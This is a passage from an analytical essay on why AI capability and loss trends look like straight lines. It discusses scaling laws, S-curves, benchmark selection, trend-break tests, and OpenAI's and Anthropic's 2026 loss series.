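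excess loss ∝ Σ *k*^(−(*α*+1)) for *k* > *n*, which is approximately proportional to *n*^(−*α*)

With *α* = 1, doubling the number of skills roughly halves the excess. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the excess falls as *N*^(−*α*). It falls more slowly with data, as *D*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)), because it takes a lot of text to provide enough examples of a rare skill.

To check the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Their networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. On real language, loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which they attribute to those tokens drawing on many skills. The theory also requires a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data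 and 0.076 for parameters. Their fits did not include a floor on the loss, so the mismatch does not clearly refute the theory.

Loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined at random. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data, which fitted much better than an exponential curve.

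Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that general features of current models fix the exponents. One is softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, softmax weakens the learning signal so that excess loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The other two features are that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and that their layers average out one another's errors. Together, the three features make excess loss fall as *C*^(−1/6), so data and architecture mainly affect the constant *K*.

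In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They predict the data exponent from how fast correlations between tokens in the text fade with distance and how much a longer context narrows down the next token. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and matched the results of training experiments on two datasets.

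The dispute matters for research. If *κ* is fixed at one sixth, a method that cuts *K* by 11% helps as much as doubling compute, at every scale. If better data or methods can raise *κ*, the benefit grows with the size of the training run. Existing fits do not settle whether *κ* is fixed. For Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, the original analysis put the data exponent at 0.28 and a replication put it at 0.37. Liu and Gore take both as close to one third, but the gap is also consistent with exponents that vary.

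### The middle of an S-curve

A percentage score cannot keep rising in a straight line, but it can look straight for most of its rise. If a score follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of compute, it stays within 1.7 percentage points of a straight line between 20% and 80%, then flattens quickly. If multiplying compute by some factor raises the score from 20% to 80%, multiplying by the same factor again raises it only to 98%.

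Repeated sampling is a well-measured example. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt each problem many times and measured "coverage", the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average of five percentage points per doubling of attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) observes that such curves typically look straight between about 20% and 80%, and S-shaped over a wider range.

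The curve for a single problem is not straight. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, the chance reaches 20% after 22 attempts and 80% after 160. For any small *p*, going from 20% to 80% takes about seven times as many attempts, so the rise is steep and short. The score on a whole benchmark rises slowly because its problems differ in difficulty. The table shows the chance of solving each of five problems, whose single-attempt success rates run from 10% down to 0.001%.

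| Attempts | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Every tenfold increase adds about 20 points until no harder problems remain. The curve is straight entirely because the problems' difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

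Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts falls as *k*^(−*b*) for large *k* if the density of problems with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. After *k* attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, and a density of that form makes their share proportional to *k*^(−*b*). On 128 mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, while the average across problems follows a power law.

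A small *b* means that many problems are very hard and progress is slow. By the formula in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many attempts, which is 4 times for *b* = 0.5 and 16 times for *b* = 0.25. A small *b* also makes coverage look straight on a logarithmic axis, for the same reason that loss looks straight on one.

Coverage overstates the accuracy a user gets unless there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. A small Llama model's coverage of a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000. When Brown and colleagues selected answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy over the same range rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

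If the line is straight because it is the middle of a logistic S-curve, converting the score to log-odds should straighten the flat ends too. Comparing the whole curves of different models also helps. Brown and colleagues found that larger and smaller models in the same family have curves of similar slope, shifted sideways, so a better model needs fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor. Forethought considers a steeper curve or a higher ceiling a greater advance than a sideways shift. Telling these changes apart requires testing both models at the same cost. The results OpenAI presented for o3 on a set of visual puzzles don't allow this comparison with the earlier o1, because the two models' costs did not overlap. The most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute per task as the cheapest version of o1.

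### Exponential inputs and a logarithmic response

Small exponents and S-curves explain lines that are straight against the logarithm of an input. If the input grows exponentially at a steady rate, these lines are also straight against time. With a power law, the input's exponential growth only approximately cancels the diminishing returns, and Lu calculates the remainder for a developer that spends the same physical resources on training every year, with excess loss falling as compute^(−0.063). In one case, the compute delivered per unit of resources doubles every two years, and in the other it never improves.

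With the doublings, excess loss falls by 9.2% of its starting value in the second five years, 7.9% in the third and 7.0% in the fourth. Without them, it falls by 3.3%, 2.0% and 1.4%. The first curve could look straight on a noisy chart, while the second visibly flattens.

A period when inputs grew unusually fast or slowly would test this explanation. The slope against time should change with the growth of inputs, while the slope against the logarithm of compute should stay the same. If a trend against time stays straight while the growth of compute slows, either some other input has started growing faster or the explanation is wrong.

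### Benchmarks chosen for the models of the day

Scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish between models, so researchers tend to publish tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, and stop reporting them once models master them. If each test's scores follow an S-curve, this selection keeps the straight middle of the curve and discards the ends.

Benchmarks do saturate quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and classified 29 as saturated, meaning that scores no longer reliably separate the top models. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. The exact count is uncertain because it depends on a choice in the calculation, which uses the square root of the number of questions and so treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks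 barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five.

Selection can hide an acceleration. Suppose models take four years to go from 20% to 80% on one benchmark, two years on its successor and one year on the next. Each chart shows a straight line, and the acceleration is visible only in the steeper slope of each new chart. The natural check is to put the benchmarks on a common scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still finds a linear rise after doing so. Selection within individual benchmarks is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation for the straight line. The check is weaker where few models have been tested on both an old benchmark and its replacement, because comparing the size of a step on each requires at least two shared models.

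The choice of tasks within a test also affects the shape of the curve. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a designer can stretch or compress part of a scale by including many tasks of one difficulty. Scores then climb steeply as models pass that level, whatever their underlying rate of improvement.

A subtler selection effect comes from which tasks are easy to measure. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr suspects that the tasks most informative about time horizons increasingly resemble the ones developers train on, because both need cheap automatic grading. If so, the measured progress would be real but would cover a narrower range of work, and progress elsewhere would be slower. Testing this would require tracking performance on a fixed, representative set of tasks for several years, including some that only people can grade.

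A line that depends on replacing benchmarks will also bend if the replacements stop. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares that the old recipe of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours is obsolete. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, and that models might master the tasks before the benchmark was ready.

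### Fixing the commonest failures first

The time horizon may grow steadily for a simpler reason than any scaling law. Developers study how their latest model fails and work first on the most common failures. A mistake that happens once in a hundred hours of work is not worth much attention while others happen every hour.

Suppose each type of failure is 20% rarer than the one before it, and each new release fixes the three most common types that remain. Each release cuts the total failure rate to 0.8³, or 51%, of its previous level. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. For example, a model with a 2% chance of failing at each step has a 50% chance of completing 34 steps, while a model with a 1% chance of failing has the same chance of completing 69. The time horizon therefore nearly doubles with every release, so it grows exponentially if releases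 come at regular intervals. In general, if each type is *q* times as common as the one before, the horizon after *s* fixes is proportional to *q*^(−*s*).

Whether a fixed number of fixes per release can make the horizon grow exponentially depends on how quickly failure frequencies fall from the most common failures to the rarest. If the frequencies follow a power law, like those of the skills in the model of Michaud and colleagues, the horizon grows only as a power of the number of releases. Exponential growth would then require developers to fix exponentially more failures each release, so inputs would again have to grow exponentially.

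METR found that GPT-5 reliably passes some tasks and reliably fails others of similar length, which offers some indirect support for this explanation. Random slips at every step would produce more mixed results, so many of the failures probably reflect particular weaknesses that developers could find and fix. But the same pattern would appear if tasks of equal length differed in difficulty. A better test would be to classify failures across several releases and see whether the most common types disappear first, and whether each release removes about the same number of types.

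The same account allows for acceleration. Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks may let developers remove several kinds of failure at once, which would shorten the doubling time without changing how failures are distributed.

### Records that become harder to beat

Progress charts often show only record scores, and records have a pattern of their own. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. In 25 categories with 1,731 world records between them, the size of an improvement, measured as a proportional cut in the time, followed a power law in the number of records already set:

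size of the *n*th improvement ∝ *n*^*β*

The average *β* was −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first. For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla used benchmark results up to November 2021 and measured improvements in log-odds. Their *β* was −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement 27% as large as the first.

When *β* is close to −1, the improvements add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so total progress plotted against that logarithm is nearly a straight line. When *β* is −0.57, returns diminish more slowly, and the total gain from twenty records is about 1.5 times the gain from ten.

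The horizontal axis here counts records, not attempts. Suppose people make independent attempts at a constant rate, all with the same spread of results. If 10% of attempts would beat the current record, beating it takes ten more tries on average. Typically, only 5% of attempts would beat the new record, so the next one takes twenty. In the long run, waiting times should grow by a factor of about 2.7 per record. In the data, they were constant or lengthened slowly, which rules out this version of the process. Records would be evenly spaced if the rate of attempts grew exponentially. But Erdil and Sevilla object that such a model can fit any series, given enough freedom to choose the number of attempts and the spread of results.

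When records are evenly spaced but their gains shrink, the curve bends downward over time. With an exponent of −0.57, the bend becomes gentle after the first few records, and the twentieth gain is still two-thirds the size of the tenth. This mechanism can be recognised by plotting the size of each gain against its place in the series.

It is uncertain whether machine learning follows a power law of this kind. The longest benchmark series had only 13 improvements. When Erdil and Sevilla predicted the last improvement on each benchmark from the earlier ones, the power law's average error was 16.9%, against 17.3% for a rule in which gains shrink exponentially and 24.0% for predicting no improvement. Gains clearly diminished, but there was too little data to show which pattern they followed. Improvements also varied so much that about one in fifty could be ten times larger than recent ones.

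### What each mechanism predicts

The table takes each mechanism on its own. In the last column, yearly research effort doubles and stays at the higher level.

| Mechanism | If inputs grow more slowly | If a harder benchmark replaces the old one | If research effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a small exponent | Loss falls more slowly over time but stays on the same curve against compute | Different test text shifts the loss by a roughly constant amount | Each level of loss takes less compute; the curve steepens only if research can raise the exponent |
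| Middle of an S-curve | The score rises more slowly and still flattens near its ceiling | The score drops, then rises through a new straight stretch | Models approach the ceiling sooner |
| Exponential inputs and a logarithmic response | The slope against time falls in proportion to the inputs' growth rate | The slope stays the same once both tests are on a common scale | The slope rises if better methods make effective compute grow faster |
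| Benchmark selection | Each benchmark lasts longer and its line is shallower | A new straight line begins; without a replacement the chart goes flat | Benchmarks wear out faster |
| Fixing the commonest failures first | The time horizon keeps its pace if fixes depend on researchers' attention, and slows if they depend on compute | The horizon changes level, and its growth depends on how quickly failures thin out on the new tasks | The doubling time halves if twice the effort fixes twice as many failures |
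| Records that become harder to beat | Records come less often, but the next gain is the same size | The count starts again, with large early gains | Records come sooner, but twice as many bring less than twice the total gain |

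## Fitting the trend and testing for a change of pace

All of these mechanisms allow progress to speed up or slow down. A trend break is the date when the slope of a fitted trend changes. To test for one, an analyst must choose which models to include, which curves to compare and how to judge the fit, and any of these choices can create a break or hide one.

### Which models and which curves

Fitting a trend to every release mixes the strongest models with small, cheap ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and they score 150 and 141 on the ECI. A run of small releases can pull the trend down while the best models keep improving. Analysts usually keep only record-setters, the models that beat everything released before them. But a lucky score also counts as a record, and it then excludes later models that are just as good.

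Release dates cause a separate problem. Suppose a company's models improve by one point a month, and it finishes a model at months 0, 6, 12 and 18. If it releases the third model five months late, at month 17, a chart of scores by release date shows a gain of 12 points in 17 months and then 6 points in one month. A fitted trend will show a sharp break at month 17, although the pace of research never changed.

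Epoch AI's April 2026 test of whether progress had accelerated used four versions of the data: the models that set records, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and that daily series with straight lines drawn between records. The last version keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

The curves that people most often compare are these, with *t* for time and *y* for the metric:

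| Curve | Formula | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | The pace never changes |
| Two-slope line | *y* = *a* + *bt*, plus *c*(*t* − *t*₁) after date *t*₁ | The pace changes once, at *t*₁ |
| S-curve | *y* = *γσ*(*δ*₁*t* + *δ*₂) | Progress levels off at *γ* |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The metric becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

Adding parameters to a curve never worsens its best fit to known data, so a two-slope line always fits at least as well as a single line. The usual remedy is to test each curve on data left out of the fit. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the rest, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. Its main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. It then checked whether dropping any one model would change which curve scored best.

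Epoch AI tried eight curves, including the hyperbola, but none levels off as an S-curve does. The test could show acceleration but was not designed to detect a coming plateau.

The same kind of check can be done by hand with Epoch AI's published ECI scores. A line fitted to the scores of the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) rises 14 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it predicts a score of 162.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. All seven later records fall within 2.4 points of the line. The line did well over these ten months, although the test is slightly too easy because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has had scores of both 154.0 and 153.1.

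### The acceleration of 2024

Reasoning models are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. In Epoch AI's test, three of four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration around that time: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted each metric nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't determine the growth rate.

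The exception was WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fitted best. It is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate break. The three metrics that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so the result may not extend to other work.

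Epoch AI puts the ECI slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The first figure is robust, changing by less than half a point when either o1-mini or Claude Fable 5 is left out. The second depends on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, with a 90% interval spanning nine points. Nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it, by 0.3 points. A line through all ten non-reasoning record-setters rises 6.4 points a year, but without GPT-4 it rises 10.8. Non-reasoning models were thus improving quite fast by 2024, and the reasoning slope is either 2.2 or 1.3 times the non-reasoning one, depending on whether GPT-4 is included.

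The date of the break is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis using two-slope lines, Epoch AI found that the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The ECI break falls five months before the first reasoning model was released in September, probably because a two-slope line has to be continuous. Reasoning models brought a jump in the ECI, and a continuous line can reach the higher level only by bending early. The separate ECI lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models would meet even earlier, in February 2024.

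METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. METR had noted a possible speed-up to one doubling every three to five months, but the evidence came from only six models. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a factor of ten a year. When ErnestScribbler adjusted for people's failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28–47% but the doubling time barely changed.

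A doubling time of 3.5 months is close to the ECI's, which is about four months at 14 points a year. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of 16.6 points a year for the ECI frontier trend, which it attributes to Epoch AI. That rate is equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months.

### Whether new tests created the break

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) offers a different explanation of the apparent change of pace in 2024. Researchers build benchmarks around current models, so new tests may have distorted the ECI and the time horizon in the same way. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of a real change.

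A test that separates models sharply could produce this distortion. Suppose two models are five points apart and a new test has a slope of 0.4 per point, so their log-odds on that test differ by 2. If the fitting procedure wrongly gives the test a slope of 0.2, it will place the models ten points apart, and the pace of progress will appear to double once the scores depend mainly on that test. The ECI estimates slopes from data to avoid such mistakes, but its estimates are weakest for new tests that few models have taken.

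A stretched scale does not easily explain the gap between the two kinds of model, because it could exaggerate o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o but could not create it. GPT-4o scored 129.1 in August 2024 and o1-mini scored 136.6 five weeks later, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

If the scale were distorted over a particular range of scores, every company should also appear to speed up when it reaches that range. OpenAI's best score went from 129 to 143 in about four months, between August and December 2024. Anthropic took eleven months to cross nearly the same range, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) to Claude Opus 4 (143). Anthropic's pace over those months was 14 points a year, compared with 11 over the year before. The scale may be stretched a little in that range, but most of OpenAI's jump must have another cause.

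### Separate breaks at separate companies

The blogger nostalgebraist drew this distinction between the two companies in a late 2026 entry in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On this reading, the 2024 break in the industry's record was OpenAI's, and Anthropic had its own break in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, but the pace of the industry's best models did not double twice to become four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later.

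Many people have instead attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with research. The main outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff saw internal evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the people who worked on the study judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves some weight because METR had unusual access, but outsiders cannot check it.

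The trend in public scores can depend heavily on a single model. Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the series ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the second rate falls to 16 points a year, so one release accounts for more than half of the apparent acceleration.

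*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart of the AECI, a version of the index for Anthropic's models that includes unreleased ones. METR's recent trend was 29 points a year. The Mythos models were much stronger, which suggested a jump, and allowing for one reduced the estimated speedup to 1.63 times the earlier pace. A fit to the Opus models without Mythos gave 34.8 points a year. If Mythos improves at 27 to 29 points a year, Opus cannot keep up that pace for long, because it would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suggests that Opus was catching up, perhaps by learning from Mythos's outputs. The refits show that progress at Anthropic became faster, but estimates of the new pace range from about 1.6 to 2 times the old one.

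### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the time horizon might be about to level off. It fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The inflection point, where growth in hours per year peaks, is 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

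An S-curve and an exponential are almost identical early on, so a small measurement error before the inflection point is enough to confuse them. For example, a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every period reaches 8 hours after three periods, 64 after six and 512 after nine. An S-curve with the same starting point and initial growth that levels off at 64 hours reaches 7.2, 32 and 57 hours at those times.

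The S-curve's better fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues judged both on the data used to fit them, because there were so few AI models. They also measured errors in units of time. A tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing to that measure, while a 15% error on GPT-5's adds about 20 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal proportional errors equal weight. Measuring errors in time is defensible for an analyst who cares about the latest models, and fitting the logarithm is defensible for one who wants the whole record to count.

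Later measurements are a fairer test. An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date on the preprint. Even the lower end of METR's interval for that model, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, so the simple S-curve has failed.

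Ge and colleagues put more weight on another model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b*(*t*) × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*(*t*))

Here *b* is the ability of the base model (the model before reasoning training) and *r* is the contribution of reasoning. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, so a long exponential trend may depend on new techniques arriving in time.

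This version is harder to test, because the flattening would begin just as METR's tasks become too easy for the models. The ECI had not slowed by June 2026. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and leave open whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning. But in their fit, base models level off from late 2024, and OpenAI has since published a direct measure of its base models.

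### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out an unreleased model and fitted two slopes for METR, 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. The second is 7.1 times the first. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

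The slow slope describes the early years poorly. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08. At 0.022 a year, the total fall from 2022 to February 2026 is 0.07 to 0.09, depending on when in 2022 GPT-3.5 is dated, so the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for roughly the whole decline. As Mowshowitz noticed, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, and loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

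A least-squares line can easily make such a step look like a steady trend. If seven models are evenly spaced over three and a half years, and the first has a loss of 0.99 and the other six have a loss of 0.91, the fitted line falls by 0.015 a year, even though the loss stays the same after the second model.

The early stretch is therefore better described as a step followed by a plateau, except for GPT-4.5. That much larger model, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. OpenAI's record loss therefore showed almost no improvement between the two releases, and part of the 2026 decline seen when counting all models was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached.

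This makes "seven times faster" a poor summary. If the earlier period was a true plateau, its slope is zero and the ratio is undefined. The earlier rate also depends on the date assigned to GPT-3.5. Using March 2022, as Epoch AI's data does, loss fell by about 0.08 a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rate rises to about 0.28 a year, well above the rate in 2026, if GPT-3.5 is instead dated to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

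The recent fall in loss is large regardless of how the early years are described. OpenAI now reports losses below 0.8, including about 0.76 for one model. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 40% to 47%. Under a power law, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a steepening fall needs an explanation.

### What could have made loss fall faster

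The simplest proposal is that OpenAI fixed a problem that had held it back. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw says it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving together. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used its computing power, which had grown in the meantime. Spud came about five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR's post should have included it.

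This is the late-release example on a larger scale. On this view, the average over the whole period is more informative than either slope. Loss fell by 0.05 to 0.06 a year, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for a model in late 2026. gw's account predicts the plateau before the break, which a lasting speed-up in research would not by itself explain.

Larger training runs and new methods are both part of that account, but either alone could explain the fall in loss. Because both lower loss, separating their effects requires figures for the compute used to train each model, which OpenAI's series does not include.

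AI-assisted research is the explanation that matters most for future progress. Help with research has to come months before the model that benefits from it, so a break in February 2026 would require substantial help from AI in 2025. AI could more easily have contributed to the models later in 2026. If OpenAI has been catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has used its backlog of methods and compute, whereas AI assistance should keep the fall fast or make it faster. Nine months of data are too few to distinguish these explanations.

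The break could also come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that OpenAI tested its models on code, which developers now train on more heavily. Loss on code could therefore fall faster than loss on language in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

Ivanov tested whether the choice of text mattered by measuring the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and loss and release date together predicted ECI scores about equally well whichever kind was used. This weakens Ord's objection but does not fully answer it, because OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of these models did.

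A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have contributed to the plateau. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If a tokenizer divides the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the total penalty is averaged over fewer tokens, and a loss of 0.91 becomes 0.96 with no change in the model's predictions. A real improvement of 5% would then not show up on the chart. This would hide progress around 2024, but it would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

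Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is the best available comparison. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

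If gw is right about OpenAI's stalled training runs, a company that had not stalled should show a smaller break, as Anthropic does. But gw's explanation does not explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Resumed scaling probably explains much of the sharp break at OpenAI. A smaller acceleration at both companies may come from something they share, such as more compute, better methods or AI assistance.

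### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss does. Kinniment and colleagues describe the MCI's method in an appendix to METR's November update. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the discrepancy in a short note, *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for instance to work through a problem in steps. Loss measures only the first ability, while ECI and MCI scores depend on both because models can write at length. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

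Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly increased capability, as measured partly by the ECI, but barely changed loss. This explains how the index could keep rising while OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

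It does not fully explain why the index did not speed up once loss began to fall. Among the open-weight models that Ivanov studied, the ECI rose 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, while the best open-weight scores rose 13.3 points a year overall, so falling loss contributed roughly the other 6.4. If the contribution from falling loss doubled and the rest stayed the same, the total would be nearly 20 points a year. For the index to stay on its old line, gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers must have shrunk as gains from pretraining grew. That could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and compute from that work to pretraining, but nobody outside the company has shown that it did.

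The index may also have sped up by too little to detect. Among OpenAI's standard models, excluding the more expensive Pro versions, the ECI rose 10.8 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 and 13.5 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Each score has a margin of error of about two to three points either way, so the 25% increase in pace could be noise. It could equally be a real acceleration, though one far smaller than sevenfold.

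METR's researchers call their explanation a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. Scoring the same models with a tight limit on how much they may write before answering would test the explanation. If it is right, an index built from those scores should rise slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and much faster from early 2026.

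## Separating compute, data and better methods

A curve can steepen because developers spend more or because they find better methods, but only better methods are relevant to the returns to research. The OpenAI series that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed does not include compute figures, so it cannot show how much of the fall in loss came from higher spending. For models whose training compute is public or easy to estimate, researchers separate the effects of spending and better methods by holding performance fixed and measuring how much the compute needed to reach it falls each year.

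### Effective compute

Suppose a developer needs 900 units of compute to reach a certain score this year, and only 300 units with next year's methods. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A developer who spends 900 units on the new methods gets a result that would have taken 2,700 units before, and 2,700 is the effective compute of that training run:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

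Growth rates multiply in the same way. If physical compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 12×. The doublings add, so 2 doublings from physical compute and 1.58 from efficiency make 3.58 in total. Efficiency therefore supplies 1.58/3.58, or 44%, of the growth (equivalently, ln 3 / ln 12). On a metric that gains 5 points per doubling of effective compute, physical compute adds 10 points a year and efficiency adds 7.9.

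Those growth rates are a few years old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5× a year and efficiency grows 2× to 6×. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 10× to 30× a year, with efficiency supplying 30% to 53% of the growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares three estimates of that share, 40%, 46% and 52%.

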